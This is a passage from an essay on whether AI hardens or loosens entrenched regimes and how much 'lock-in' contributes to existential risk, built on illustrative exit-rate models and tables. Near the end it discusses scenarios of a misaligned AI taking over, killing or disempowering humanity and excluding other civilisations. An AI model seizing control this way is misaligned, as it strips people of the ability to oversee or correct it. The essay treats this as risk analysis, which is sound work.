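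Institutions also differ in what they are slow to do. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming part of the core workings of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can protect against the risks. A power company can install a system on its own authority, but the rules for that system need agreement among many people. When adoption is faster than oversight, a mistake can become expensive to undo before anyone has the authority to undo it.

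### Loosening first, hardening later

AI might loosen entrenched arrangements during the transition to AGI and then lock in whatever arrangements emerge. During the transition, the price of expertise falls and old sources of wealth lose their value, while rulers still need many human soldiers and workers. Once rulers no longer need them, whoever holds power may be able to keep it.

Suppose the transition lasts ten years and any regime has a 10% chance of falling each year (all numbers here are invented). A bad regime then has a 65% chance of falling during the transition. If half of all replacements are also bad, and no replacement falls, the chance of a bad regime at the end is still about 67% (35% that the first survives, plus half of 65%). A good regime has about a 33% chance of giving way to a bad one. If the yearly chance of falling then drops to 0.01%, whatever regime is in place has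 a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. Loosening entrenchment therefore helps only if better regimes tend to replace worse ones, and fallen autocracies have more often given way to new autocracies.

This sequence is a hypothesis, and hardening may come first in some countries. Chinese police were buying facial recognition years before ordinary people had capable AI advisers. If several powers keep competing after the transition, hardening may never be complete.

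### Keeping options open

If the transition does determine what lasts, it makes sense to delay irreversible decisions until people understand them better. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill collects ways to do this that address different causes of persistence. He warns that some may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

| Proposal | Cause of persistence it addresses | Main weakness |
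|---|---|---|
| "Deliberative AI" for fact-checking, forecasting, policy advice and diplomacy | People don't know of a better option or can't agree on one | Those in power may ignore the advice |
| Laws and institutions that expire unless renewed | Founders bind their successors | Renewal can become automatic |
| AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with coups, with several suppliers of military AI | Rulers no longer need people who might refuse | Rulers may change the law |
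| Communication tools that resist censorship | Opponents can't organise | Surveillance also improves |
| Delaying claims to resources in space | Whoever arrives first keeps them | One country may break the agreement |
| Slowing the period when AI rapidly improves AI | Mistakes become fixed before anyone notices | Rivals may race ahead |

Temporary agreements have the best precedent. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. But an expiry date guarantees only a vote on renewal. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still always renews it before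 it expires each April.

MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy and the normal delay in adopting new technology. His discussion of voting suggests that advice won't be enough to loosen entrenchment. Researchers have known for decades about methods that represent voters better than electing whoever gets the most votes, yet he finds that major institutions have hardly used them, because a new method changes who holds power. He overstates this, since many countries have moved to proportional representation. But the obstacle is real, and an AI adviser can't remove it by explaining the better method more clearly.

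A country with a large lead in AI could slow or pause development without falling behind, but the same lead might let it dominate everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a leading country that divides power among several companies and has strong protections against a takeover.

### What would show which effect is winning

The earliest evidence will probably come from switching costs. If organisations can replace an AI supplier in weeks even after building their procedures around it, AI is loosening their dependence. One useful measurement would be how long the Pentagon actually takes to remove Anthropic's products. Another is how many AI-written changes people adopt when somebody else gets most of the benefit. If Bloomberg's figures of 34% and 10% rise as testing improves, the remaining obstacle was mostly technical, and if they don't,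 the obstacle is incentives.

The most direct measure of political entrenchment is how often autocracies end. Autocracies have a median unbroken spell of 28 years, so about 13 of every 60 should end in a decade. If that rate hadn't changed, six or fewer would end only about 1% of the time. Seeing so few would be good evidence that autocracies had become more entrenched, but it would take a decade to collect and might come too late to be useful.

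Access to AI will probably change sooner. Loosening is more likely if opposition parties, unions and courts can use models about as capable as those that governments and the largest companies keep for themselves. Other good signs would be that governments let emergency powers expire on time, or that an incumbent obeyed a decision that an AI-mediated assembly made against the incumbent's interests.

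## How the share depends on how long lock-in lasts

Whether AI hardens bad arrangements or loosens them, their weight in existential risk depends on how long they last. A simple model shows how strongly. Its inputs are illustrations, not estimates:

- AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, which costs the whole future.
- It has a 10% chance of causing a bad lock-in, which costs half of the future's value for as long as it lasts.
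- The future would otherwise last a million years, and every year is worth the same.

If a lock-in has a constant exit rate *r*, its chance of still being in place after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over a future of length *T* gives the part of the future that the lock-in affects:

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

At an exit rate of 1% a century, *rT* is 100 and the affected part of the future is 1%. The expected loss from lock-in is then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.05% of the future's value. The expected loss from extinction is 5%, so lock-in accounts for about 1% of the total. If the lock-in never ends, its expected loss is also 5%, and it accounts for half.

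| Exit rate per century | Average life | Part of the future affected | Lock-in's share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 63% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 10 million years | 95% | 49% |
| 0 | For ever | 100% | 50% |

A tyranny with an average life of 10,000 years would last longer than all of recorded history so far and still hardly count toward existential risk. But a regime with some chance of ending would do nearly as much damage as a permanent one if it lasted about as long as the future would otherwise have lasted.

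### Not knowing the exit rate

Nobody knows what the exit rate would be. Suppose we give 20% credence to a rate of zero and 80% to a rate of 1% a century. These rates lead to very different futures, so we have to average the damage rather than the rates. The expected part of the future affected by lock-in is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1%, or 20.8%. The expected loss from lock-in is then 1.04% of the future's value, and lock-in's share of existential risk is about 17%. Averaging the rates would give 0.8% a century and understate the share at just over 1%.

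Permanent lock-in accounts for 96% of the expected loss from lock-in. If the exit rate for non-permanent lock-in were ten times higher, lock-in's share of existential risk would barely change, from 17.2% to 16.7%. Raising the probability assigned to permanence from 20% to 40% would increase the share to 29%, and lowering it to 2% would reduce the share to 3%.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same exponential formula to ask how long our influence on the future lasts. He notes that when we are unsure of the rate, the lowest rate we consider possible eventually determines the answer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains why. If we watch an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope and it doesn't decay, we learn that it is probably one of the long-lived kinds, even though the atom itself has become no more stable. People living under a locked-in regime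 could learn about it in the same way, though very slowly. With the credences above, if the regime survived 300 years, their credence that it was permanent would rise only from 20% to 20.5%, and after 10,000 years it would be 40%.

The result holds even if we give no credence to a rate of exactly zero. If we spread our credence equally over the five positive rates in the table, the affected part is 34% and the share is 25%. If we spread it evenly between 0 and 2% a century, both fall to 3%, because much less credence goes to extremely low rates.

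The 20% is the chance that AI would remove practically every cause of collapse. Historical averages provide little direct evidence about that chance. Past constitutions, regimes and states have nearly all ended at rates far above 1% a century, but those rates affect only the part of the calculation that hardly changes the result. History provides indirect evidence by showing how many causes of collapse there have been and how rarely an institution escaped them all.

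One rule of thumb estimates how long something will last from its age alone. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned that we probably aren't observing it at a special moment in its life, which implies a 50% chance that it lasts at least as long again. By the same rule, a ten-year-old regime has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a million years. Gott tested his method on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper appeared. Ord reports that about 94% of them left office within the range Gott had predicted with 95% confidence.

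But the data on leaders' careers test the rule only over decades, and Ord warns against trusting such distributions far beyond the data. The rule also assumes that we know nothing else about the regime, and we already know some ways in which a world government with AI enforcers would differ from every earlier regime. Still, anyone who gives permanence a 20% chance has to base that figure on an argument about AI, and the historical record is a good reason to expect that argument to be strong.

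### Lock-in escape velocity

A constant exit rate may be the wrong assumption if rulers can use their time in power to make themselves harder to remove. In what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*, rulers use each period of secure power to gain another twice as long. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that rulers may start out wanting only to stay in office, and fix particular laws or values later. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, or even wants it.

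Whether such rulers last for ever depends on how fast their risk falls. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, their chance of surviving ten periods is 35%, their chance of surviving 100 is about 0.003%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, their chance of surviving for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

The condition is that the chances of losing power in each period add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%. Here the sum is 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, or 20%. A falling risk isn't enough. Suppose the risk in each period is 10% divided by the period's number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on. The rulers have a 47% chance of surviving 1,000 periods and a 24% chance of surviving a million, but they will eventually fall because these risks have no finite sum. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) describes the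 lifetimes of technologies with a risk that declines in this way, so something can become more durable with age and still be certain to end.

MacAskill's doubling periods don't meet the condition either, unless the risk per period also falls. If the rulers face a 10% risk in each period, and the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, they have about a 17% chance of getting through the 17 periods that add up to 1.3 million years, and about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years. Those odds are far better than with a 10% risk every decade, but they still don't make the lock-in permanent. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay collection on the subject, MacAskill gives the requirement in terms of the exit rate, which has to fall faster than 1/*t*.

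A real regime would struggle to meet this because some risks don't shrink. If a constant risk of 0.1% per period were added to the halving one, the chance of surviving 1,000 periods would fall from 81% to about 30%, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. The constant risk might come from a flaw in software that every enforcer runs, or from aliens. Over a finite future, the regime could tolerate some remaining risk, but to keep the total below 10% over a million years, that risk would have to average less than about one in a million per decade. Rulers might achieve this, but no one could confirm it from experience.

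For lock-in to last, the rulers also have to keep wanting the same thing. In a comment on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, Jacob Watts pointed out that MacAskill's story assumes their motives stay the same while their power grows. A ruler might lose interest after a thousand years, or use AI to make sure he never does.

MacAskill hopes that good arrangements could grow in the same way. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, realise during that month that it needs longer, and extend the pause. He also imagines a world convention that writes a constitution meant to last one year and then renegotiates it. Watts replied that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions could equally be a slide into lock-in.

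The 81% figure follows from assuming that the risk halves, and no past institution has shown a decline like that. Constitutions seem to become only slightly safer with age, and premodern states became more fragile over their first two centuries. Escape velocity is a good reason not to assume a constant exit rate, but it can't by itself justify high confidence that lock-in would be permanent.

### Severity and the length of the future

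The model's assumption that a lock-in destroys half the future's value is as uncertain as the exit rate. With the 20% credence in permanence, the share would rise from 17% to 29% if a lock-in destroyed all value while it lasted, and fall to 4% if it destroyed a tenth. A world full of suffering could be worse than an empty one, and if it were as bad as the normal future would have been good, the share would be 45%.

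Forethought argues that a stable world dictatorship could fall anywhere on this scale, depending mostly on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill expects the people likely to become world dictators to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, which makes terrible outcomes more likely. The average severity could therefore be well above that of a typical case.

The length of the future matters a great deal if we are sure that the lock-in will end, and much less if we aren't.

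| Length of the future | Share if the exit rate is certainly 1% a century | Share with 20% credence in permanence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 39% | 41% |
| 1 million years | 1% | 17% |
| 1 billion years | 0.001% | 17% |

Someone who cares only about the next few thousand years should therefore worry about tyrannies that someone who cares about the next billion could almost ignore. Tarsney suspects that even people who give great weight to the far future should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions, because few effects of our actions may last longer than that.

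The model also treats every year as equally valuable, although a civilisation that spreads through space would grow. In one of Tarsney's models, settlers move outwards at a constant speed, so the number of stars they reach rises roughly with the cube of time. If value grew this way for a million years, nearly all of it would come late. A lock-in with an exit rate of 1% a century would affect only about one part in four million of the total while allowing settlement to continue. A regime that prevented settlement for 10,000 years would do much more harm. It would delay growth by 1% of the million years, and because total value rises with the fourth power of the time available, about 4% would be lost.

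### If another civilisation replaced ours

Extinction may be less permanent than the model assumes. MacAskill gives roughly even odds that another species would replace us and, if none did, roughly even odds that aliens would. If the replacements did as well as we would, preventing extinction would be about 75% less valuable. The expected loss from extinction in the model would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and lock-in's share would rise from 17% to about 45%.

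The argument also makes a permanent lock-in into a mediocre world worse than extinction, provided the regime keeps other civilisations out. Extinction would now lose a quarter of the future's value, while the lock-in would still lose half.

Tarsney includes the same idea in his model, where a replacement undoes extinction. Extinction therefore has its own exit rate, which he thinks is at most one in a million per year. It could be far lower, since plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. He also suspects that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, which would give lock-in a higher exit rate.

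There are several reasons to doubt the 75%:

- **Waiting.** Another species might need hundreds of millions of years, so in a million-year future there would be almost no time for a replacement. The discount makes sense for a billion-year future, but even there the delay is expensive. If the replacement arrived after 300 million years, extinction would cost about 48% of the future's value, not 25%, and lock-in's share would be 30%.
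- **Damage to the Earth.** MacAskill concedes that whatever killed us might also make the planet much less habitable. If only aliens could replace us, the share would be 29%.
- **Worse successors.** *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI might colonise space after us, but that the results may be worse in expectation than if our descendants did it. If replacements did half as well as we would, the share would be 25%.

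*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* takes the opposite view on the last point. It assumes that descendants of humans are nothing special, which makes preventing extinction alone worth much less. We have no alien civilisations to compare ourselves with, so which view to take depends mostly on the starting assumption.

MacAskill also raises a more serious objection that applies to AI. An AI that killed humanity would plausibly keep aliens out of our part of the cosmos, and it might not let another species take over the Earth. The loss from extinction then depends on what the AI's civilisation is worth. If it is worth nothing, extinction again destroys all the future's value and lock-in's share returns to 17%, while the share is 29% if it is worth half as much as ours. The full discount better fits a case where AI helps someone release a deadly virus and then stops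 working because nobody is left to maintain it. Since much of the concern about extinction from AI is about takeover, 45% is too high for most of the risk.

### Probability and value lost

All these shares measure expected value lost, and they include lock-ins that end. But an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. In the model, lock-in has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of being permanent if it does, so the chance of permanent lock-in is 2%, compared with 5% for extinction. If losing half the future's value is enough to count as an existential catastrophe, lock-in accounts for 2 of the 7 percentage points of existential risk, or 29% by probability, compared with 17% by expected value lost.

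The share by probability also depends on how much value must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. If the lock-in removed 49% of the future's value, it would no longer count as one, and its share by probability would drop to zero, though its share by value would stay at about 17%.

Bostrom has suggested that the difference between counting existential catastrophes and comparing expected value rarely matters, because likely futures are either very good or very bad. Forethought disputes that with an example in which the two methods lead to opposite choices. A strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable forever. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes would accept the government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its potential.

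An AI takeover that leaves survivors is the hardest case to classify. Forethought counts it as an existential catastrophe if the AI keeps humans alive much as we conserve giant pandas and the future has almost no value. Because people survive, it is a non-extinction lock-in. But in *Better Futures*, MacAskill groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a failure to "survive", and treats the quality of the remaining futures as a separate problem.

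If we add to the model a 5% chance of a takeover that leaves survivors but permanently destroys all of the future's value, the share of risk from lock-in depends mainly on whether we count that takeover as lock-in.

| Method | Takeover with survivors counted as lock-in | Takeover with survivors counted with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | 58% | 17% |
| By value lost | 55% | 9% |

The first column shows how much of the risk would leave people alive. The second is more useful for deciding what to work on. Preventing a misaligned AI from taking over is largely the same task whether or not it would kill everyone, but preventing a human dictatorship requires different safeguards.

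The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every takeover is permanent. If takeovers with survivors had the same 20% chance of being permanent as the other lock-ins, and otherwise had a 1% chance of ending each century, the first column would fall to 38% by probability and 29% by value.
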